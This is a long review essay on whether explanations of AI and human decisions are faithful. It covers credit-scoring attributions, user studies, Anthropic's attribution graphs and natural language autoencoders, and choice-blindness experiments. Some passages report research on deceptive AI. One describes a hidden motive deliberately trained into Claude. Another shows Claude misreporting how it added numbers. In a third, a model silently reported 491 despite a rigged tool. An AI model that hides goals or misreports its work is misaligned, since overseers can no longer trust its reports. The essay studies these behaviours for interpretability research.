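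The setting helped less with joint effects. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

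Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither any weight. The refusal in the loan example works like this.

This analysis covers only criteria that compare the model's scores on different inputs, so they unsurprisingly share a standard of accuracy. A lender could store the loan rule as a formula or as a table of four scores. Only the formula involves addition, but both give the same outputs, so no test of this kind could distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that some tests rely on the assumption that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and would prefer researchers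 to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of case.

Developers can also deliberately build a system so that its explanations look acceptable when its real grounds are not.

A good score for faithfulness does not show that a model is fair. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which human-rights articles were at issue in European court cases, with and without a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The penalty made SHAP explanations worse on sufficiency in all five repetitions, but changed neither the model's accuracy nor its disparities between groups. An auditor who looked only at the explanation scores might have drawn a false conclusion about fairness.

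A faithful explanation also does not show that the model is right about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a model can predict outcomes accurately without working the way the world does, and that a better description of the model cannot change that. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. If savings predict repayment only because people with savings tend to have wealthy parents, "you have no savings" may be a faithful explanation of the refusal, but saving up might not make the applicant any more likely to repay.

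### Whether readers learn anything from a correct explanation

Researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation gives its reader a better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw wavy lines on a chart and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to each class A line and a valley to each class B line. Each peak or valley covered 30 of the line's 200 points and sat among random wiggles of about the same size. A coloured overlay showed which part of the line had supposedly determined its class, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley.

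For a quarter of the participants, the overlay covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped with that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted 20 more without help. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average share predicted correctly | Described the rule correctly |
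|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanation correctness was 70 percent than when it was 100 percent. It did not fall noticeably further at 55 percent, and the researchers could rule out an additional drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive because the data fit anything from a slight benefit of the less correct explanations to a loss of almost 15 points.

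The average scores don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the outputs, while many of the others did little better than chance. When the explanations were 70 or 55 percent correct, no one predicted more than 75 percent of the outputs. Errors in the explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

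Some people who predicted the AI's decisions well did not correctly describe its rule. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, 9 described a different rule, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words. But a loan applicant who can predict a lender's refusals without knowing the reasons for them might contest a refusal on the wrong grounds. People's sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. In the 55 percent group, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance.

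The result gives developers a reason to doubt that a small gain on a faithfulness score will make any difference to users, but it doesn't set a minimum score for explanation methods. "70 percent correct" here refers to the position of a coloured band, which doesn't translate into a score on a deletion test, and the errors of real methods may be more scattered. Every participant also received some explanation, so the study can't show whether a 70 percent correct explanation is better or worse than none.

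### Whether decisions improve

Predicting a system's output is different from making a good decision with its help. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller difference means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one without them about 52 or 53 times in 100.

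Even this estimate may be too high, because experiments with a high risk of bias reported larger benefits. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* looks more encouraging. It reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured an effect on clinical decisions, and no change in four. However, some of those studies compared doctors working alone with doctors who had both AI advice and explanations. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, but the advice could account for most or all of the gain. Haag's comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, so it is better evidence of what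 explanations add.

An average effect near zero could hide two opposite effects, with explanations leading people to accept more good advice and also more bad advice. Haag measured only how often people were right. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people follow an AI whether or not it was correct, and others in which explanations reduced unwarranted reliance. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, with no measurable fall in how often they overruled wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

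Explanations may help people more when they also learn the right answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also saw the right answers, it tended to do better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

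If explanations need feedback to be useful, lending is a difficult setting for them. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer could therefore read thousands of explanations of refusals without learning which ones to distrust.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2018 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and instead use models that people can read directly. The model would then be its own explanation, so no separate tool could misdescribe it.

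Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as accurately as complex ones when the data consists of a moderate number of meaningful entries, as in a loan application. Rudin cites a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted reoffending roughly as well as COMPAS. The argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Martens and colleagues describe complex models as the state of the art even for data in tables, so a lender would be wise to measure the difference in accuracy on its own records.

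The accuracy lost by simplifying also depends on what the simplification removes. The rule "approve anyone with both a job and savings" is simpler than the loan formula and makes the same four decisions. The straight-line rule that best fits the four scores is also simpler, but it wrongly approves anyone with only a job. If a quarter of applicants had a job but no savings, a quarter of its decisions would be wrong.

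Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is readable should be tested like any other. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that control how much each word draws on the others. Researchers at first treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the reasons for an output. It is much safer to treat a short list of rules as an explanation. There is still little evidence on whether readable models lead to better decisions, since most of the experiments Haag reviewed used post-hoc explanations.

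The loan rule is about as readable as a model can be, but the lender still has to decide which reason to give a refused applicant. "You need both a job and savings" suits most readers, but a rule with thirty features might offer hundreds of ways to qualify, and the lender would have to choose which to mention.

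## Tracing a decision through a neural network's internal computation

If a readable model is not accurate enough, a lender may use a neural network instead. Recording every number the network computes for an application doesn't explain the decision, because the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

The network's parameters are the same for every applicant, but its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer, depend on the input. Explaining a single output therefore means making sense of a great many activations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models, mentions billions of computations for every word a model writes.

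The activations are also hard to read one at a time. Suppose someone trains a small network to reproduce the loan rule, and one of its layers turns J and S into two new numbers, J + S and J − S. An applicant with only a job produces 1 and 1, and an applicant with only savings produces 1 and −1. Neither number stands for a steady job or savings on its own, but half their sum is J and half their difference is S, so later layers can recover both facts and compute the right score. Such a pattern across several activations is an internal feature, as opposed to the recorded facts that go into the model. Large networks are even harder to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that they seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons (individual computing units), so one neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts.

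A network may contain a pattern without using it, so researchers intervene by changing an internal quantity partway through the computation and checking whether the output changes. In the small loan network, the refused applicant produces 0 and 0. Adding 1 to both numbers is the internal equivalent of giving the applicant a job, so the score should rise from 50 to 65. If it doesn't, the later layers are not using the pattern in that way.

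Interventions can also distinguish the loan formula from a table of the same four scores, which comparing outputs cannot do. Removing the formula's step that adds the joint 20 points lowers an approved applicant's score from 90 to 70, but the table has no such step to remove.

### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing a single output of a language model back through the network (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

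In a language model, attention moves information between words, and blocks of neurons then process it at each word. The researchers trained a second network to imitate and replace the neuron blocks, penalising it for using many of its internal features at once. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical word or word fragment. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas, and the researchers label them by reading passages that activate them.

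The replacement imitates the original model only roughly. In tests on a smaller model, swapping it in left the most likely next word unchanged in only about half of cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement's errors by adding "error nodes" and copy the attention pattern from the original model. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly because they built it to match, but it could still reach that output in a different way.

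**Trace.** With attention held fixed, the contributions from one internal feature to the next simply add up. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. Drawing every contribution as an arrow, from the words of the prompt through to the answer, gives an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

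Software prunes the graph by removing the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for.

Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group by hand those that seem to play the same role. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". A shortcut operates alongside these two steps.

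The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" group and activated a "California" group that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) regard this kind of test as the best standard available. The result comes from the original model, so the predicted effects would tend not to appear if the replacement misdescribed the computation. They add that the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features researchers manipulate still belong to the replacement.

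Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical answer, which is closer to the decisions people want explained. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but internal features for it were active, and the pregnancy and high blood pressure contributed most to them. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. A doctor could use this explanation because it includes an intermediate diagnosis and the facts behind it. Other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and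 the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing possible heart conditions.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model computed.

The method leaves a large gap in explaining attention. It copies the attention pattern, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to an internal feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A similar explanation would not tell a refused applicant the reason for the refusal.

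Error nodes can hide the rest of the computation behind a decision. Researchers gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain a decision. Claude declines questions about people by default, and familiar names suppress the features that produce this response. If Claude makes up an answer about someone whose name it recognises, it does so partly because those features were inactive. To find this out, researchers have to know which inactive features to look for among millions.

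The researchers usually set a group to the negative of its original value rather than to zero, often in whichever layers produce the largest effect. In the loan formula, setting the joint 20 points to zero leaves an approved applicant with 70, which is still enough for the loan. Reversing them to −20 leaves the applicant with 50, and the lender refuses. A strong intervention can therefore show that a quantity can change the decision without showing that the decision depended on it.

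Ameisen and colleagues also made matching changes in the replacement model and the original to see whether the effects agreed. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check how an internal feature responds to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two kinds of route. Some estimate the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to one for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits to look up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

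When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular numbers. If the model had added 9 to itself, the answer would end in 8, but by that reasoning suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91. The 98 also doesn't rule out the method taught in schools, because 9 + 9 carries a one, just as 6 + 9 does.

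The effects inside the network are better evidence. Suppressing the last-digit features left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit route. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so the two would not be so separate.

Haiku uses the same lookup outside explicit arithmetic problems. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, and Haiku predicted the year of publication, 1995. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, so the final digits are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

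Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. To explain the mismatch, they propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Other evidence is needed to determine whether models usually misreport how they work.

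The model's account is a good justification of the answer 95 because anyone can check it, but it does not accurately describe what caused the model to give that answer. Because the graph is partial, it cannot rule out some carrying in the unexplained part. But the model's account omits the rough estimate, which the interventions confirm contributes to the final sum.

### Turning activations into sentences

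According to Lindsey and colleagues, someone with practice usually needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and testing it takes longer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool whose results anybody can read. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations h from one layer at one word and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If its attempt is ĥ, training tries to make the squared distance

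‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the round trip takes the place of an answer key.

This objective does not require readable English. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both halves on summaries that another Claude model had written, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

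FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

This was 0.3 to 0.4 after the preliminary training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 percent.

The gain was larger when an AI investigator tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Claude. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data that had produced the motive, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

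The descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to check. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to a cause that a graph of one prompt would not have contained: training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

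The descriptions can also contain false statements. One, written for a couplet about a rabbit, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Readers can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's computation this way.

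To show that the descriptions have some connection to the output, the researchers edited the rabbit description to mention a mouse. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

### Tests against known answers

Šekrst and Geld object that a successful round trip shows only that a description identifies an activation, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports their objection. An autoencoder that started out with implausible descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70). But a language model acting as judge found 0.7 percent of that autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for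 the normal one. Plausible claims can still be false, but a training objective that barely distinguishes these two autoencoders is not selecting for sensible descriptions.

Other researchers have used cases where they know what the activations should contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The descriptions of their activations included the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, often enough for someone reading many of them to notice it.

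In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge things such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had encoded but could not report when asked. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training reduced false claims, but training for longer made some results worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

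These tests measure what information the activations contain. An explanation of a decision also has to identify which of that information influenced the decision, and results on this are much weaker. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a model answered a multiple-choice question in which a mark pointed to a wrong option. If removing the mark changed the model's wrong answer, the mark had influenced it. The descriptions became no better at revealing this influence after early training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped much.

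Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied the same problem in behaviour that arose naturally. For example, the open model Gemma misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had been causing the mistake. They collected many such edits and asked another AI to predict which ones would change a model's behaviour. The AI predicted no better with the descriptions, or with either of two other tools for reading activations, than it did from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

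Both papers have Anthropic staff among their authors, which makes the unfavourable results more convincing. The results don't count against attribution graphs, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene in the network. They do suggest that editing the input and rerunning the model is a better way to find out what would have changed an output. A full investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2. Reading activations is more useful for finding intermediate steps, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

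### Complete accounts and partial ones

Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed this field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. The research programmes they cover include an "ambitious" one, which seeks complete accounts of how networks work, and a "pragmatic" one, which aims at particular safety tasks.

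Some trained networks can be explained completely. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) presents a full verification of a small language-model-style network that adds whole numbers. The researchers then inserted that network into a larger one and trained the larger network to subtract as well. The larger network reused much of the addition machinery, which made it easier to verify. If big models also build most of their abilities from reusable parts, understanding those parts might eventually make it possible to understand the whole model. Anthropic's replacement networks also became more accurate as the researchers made them larger.

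But the addition network does one job, for which people already knew an exact method. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Nobody could read such a graph, so a complete account might be about as hard to understand as the raw activations. A supporter of the ambitious programme could reply that people could store the account in software and look up one answer at a time, without reading all of it. That would help if the account were correct, but the researchers don't yet have a complete account of a large model.

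For explaining individual decisions today, the evidence favours the pragmatic view. How useful a partial account is depends on the claim it is meant to support. The medical graph and its intervention are good evidence that the preeclampsia features affected the answer, even without an account of everything else in the network. Showing that something had no effect is much harder. Suppose a refused applicant suspects that a lender's network inferred their ethnicity from their address and counted it against them. If researchers found an internal feature for ethnicity, and suppressing it reversed the refusal, the applicant would have a strong complaint. If they found none, the influence could still lie in the attention pattern or the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues similarly would treat a safety check that finds no problem as only modest evidence that there isn't one.

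## How accurately people explain their own decisions

If a loan officer, rather than a network, had refused the applicant who suspects discrimination, the applicant could ask why. The officer would probably give a reason and believe it. Nobody can check that reason directly, so psychologists test such answers indirectly. Some plant an influence on the choice and see whether the chooser mentions it. (Researchers now do the same with language models.) Other psychologists record many choices, work out how much each factor counted, and compare that with what the chooser reports. The two approaches have led to very different conclusions about how well people know their own reasons.

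### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Knit, weave and sheerness seemed much more plausible reasons for a preference, even though the pairs did not differ in them. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

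People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of the experiments, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

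Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by applying a general theory about what causes choices of that sort, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, someone asked why they enjoyed a party may say they liked the guests because they believe that is why people enjoy parties. The theory is often right, which makes the explanation right too, but an outsider with the same theory could have given the same explanation. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation.

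Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with a job application. Women read a long file about a candidate for a post as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the candidate was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted these effects from a one-line description of each detail.

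| Rating of the candidate | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate for the intelligence rating, where everybody knows that academic results ought to count, but close to useless for the other three ratings. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on each rating. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, under which a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

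### Objections to the early experiments

Several of the best objections appear in the 1977 paper itself. One is that the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This matters less than it might seem, because the researchers were poor at predicting which influences would work. A more serious objection is that shoppers may have suspected that an item's position had swayed them and denied it to avoid looking silly.

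A planted influence may also be only one of several causes. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the intended answer. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10 to 20 percent. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and students said things like "I like the Tide box". But if 10 percent would have given the intended answer without the pairs, so would about half of the students who gave it after memorising them, and their reasons could be true. Even for the others, the pair presumably worked only because they already knew the brand. Similarly, under the loan rule, an approved applicant who credits their job is right, even though the savings were just as necessary.

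The shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings can be defended in a similar way. Nobody knows exactly why position mattered, but Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers have a habit of looking at everything before choosing. If this habit made the last pair look finer, a shopper who said "it seemed sheerer" was correctly reporting an intermediate step in the decision and was unaware only of its cause.

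*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new experiments are open to demand characteristics, which are hints about the answer the researcher expects. For example, asking someone whether a noise affected their opinion of a film suggests that it might have. The paper also argues that the comparison with outsiders is confounded, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader of the job file might remember what impressed her, while an outsider guesses it.

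This objection is fair for the intelligence rating, where both groups were right. It is weaker for the other three ratings, because readers who remembered their real reasons should not have made the same mistakes as outsiders who were guessing. However, each correlation with the actual effects is based on only five details, so the low figures are imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the experiment with different statistical tests found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons.

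### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observe that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had devised one the year before, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then presented the chosen photograph again and asked for the reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph instead.

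People noticed the swap at the time in only 13 percent of these trials. In most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. The team named the effect choice blindness. According to a British Psychological Society digest, the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence.

If someone explains a choice by praising the smile of the woman they rejected, her smile cannot be why they chose the other one. Johansson and colleagues suggested that people may also make up reasons for choices they really did make, since the two sets of explanations look so alike. The similarity alone doesn't show this, because a true account and an invented one can be equally detailed and confident, just as a faithful explanation of a model and a merely plausible one can read the same way. It does mean that a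 listener cannot tell from the wording whether an explanation is true.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore and got a similar result. They swapped five faces for each of 32 people, who reported 16.9 percent of the swaps as they happened. By the end, 75 percent had mentioned the problem at least once, either during the task or in answer to a general question afterwards. When the researchers explained that one group had seen swaps and another had not, 81 percent placed themselves in the group with swaps. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these late answers may be guesses, but some people may also have noticed something and kept quiet.

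### Political opinions and widened pupils

People might care too little about strangers' faces to remember which one they picked, but political opinions should be harder to switch unnoticed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Argentina before the 2015 presidential run-off. 3,106 people completed an online survey, marking how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The website then showed them four of their answers again. For most participants, it had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. It asked how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it.

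People left 55 percent of the 4,848 altered answers uncorrected. They also corrected about 7 percent of unaltered answers, so a few of the apparent detections were probably changes of mind. Some of the alterations were small, because the website always placed the altered answer slightly beyond the midpoint. Someone who had barely agreed with a statement now appeared to barely disagree. People with stronger views corrected the alterations more often. Government supporters were better at catching changes to their answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching changes to their answers about corruption.

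The online survey did not ask for reasons, but a smaller version on the streets of Buenos Aires did. There, 56 people filled in the questionnaire on paper, and trained magicians secretly replaced it with an altered copy. Participants noticed 40 percent of the altered answers they had to justify. They thought they had made these mistakes themselves, and none suspected a trick. None changed their voting intention, even after the interviewer added up the altered answers and told them that they leaned towards the other candidate. An earlier Swedish experiment found that such feedback did shift voting intentions.

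People who left an altered answer alone had an average confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale, so some of them seem to have had doubts. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. A simpler possibility is that people were consciously unsure and did not bother to object.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments on whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In the main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and then had to explain their choices. The computer swapped eight of the photographs. An eye tracker measured the participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised.

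Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened about as much at unreported swaps as at reported ones. Ten participants had reported no swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph in front of them even though they had not chosen it. If they knew this at the time, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

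The evidence was weaker in the second experiment, which was closer to the original study because it used black-and-white faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked about 9 percent of the other pairs. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor identified later. This could mean that they noticed and then forgot, but pupils also widen with mental effort, and an earlier team had attributed a similar result to effort. Identifying a swapped pair later doesn't prove that participants noticed the swap at the time either, since they may have worked it out from what they remembered.

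Grassi and colleagues say they have conclusive evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it. That seems right for their colour photographs, but the evidence can't show how many people were fooled in 2005. Their participants looked at each swapped picture for five seconds before speaking and reported more than half of the swaps, compared with 13 percent in 2005, when an experimenter used sleight of hand. People may also be more reluctant to accuse an experimenter of cheating than to point out a computer error. The 13 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of swaps people reported, which is lower than the share they noticed.

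### Reported weights for homes and films

The strongest evidence that people do know their own reasons comes from choices with several listed factors. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the three main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, with nine attributes of each shown in a table. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

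In the standard model of such choices, people give each option a value

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is how the option scores on an attribute and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. They then tend to pick the option with the higher value. The researchers found the weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices. They also allowed for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, counting every relevant attribute equally, and noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. These combine into six possible methods besides, or including, the full calculation, depending on how one counts them, and the researchers treated a random guess as having a one-in-six chance of being right.

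After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but had not told them they would have to report it.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
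| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | no observers | 0.32 |
| Choosers who reported every shortcut correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

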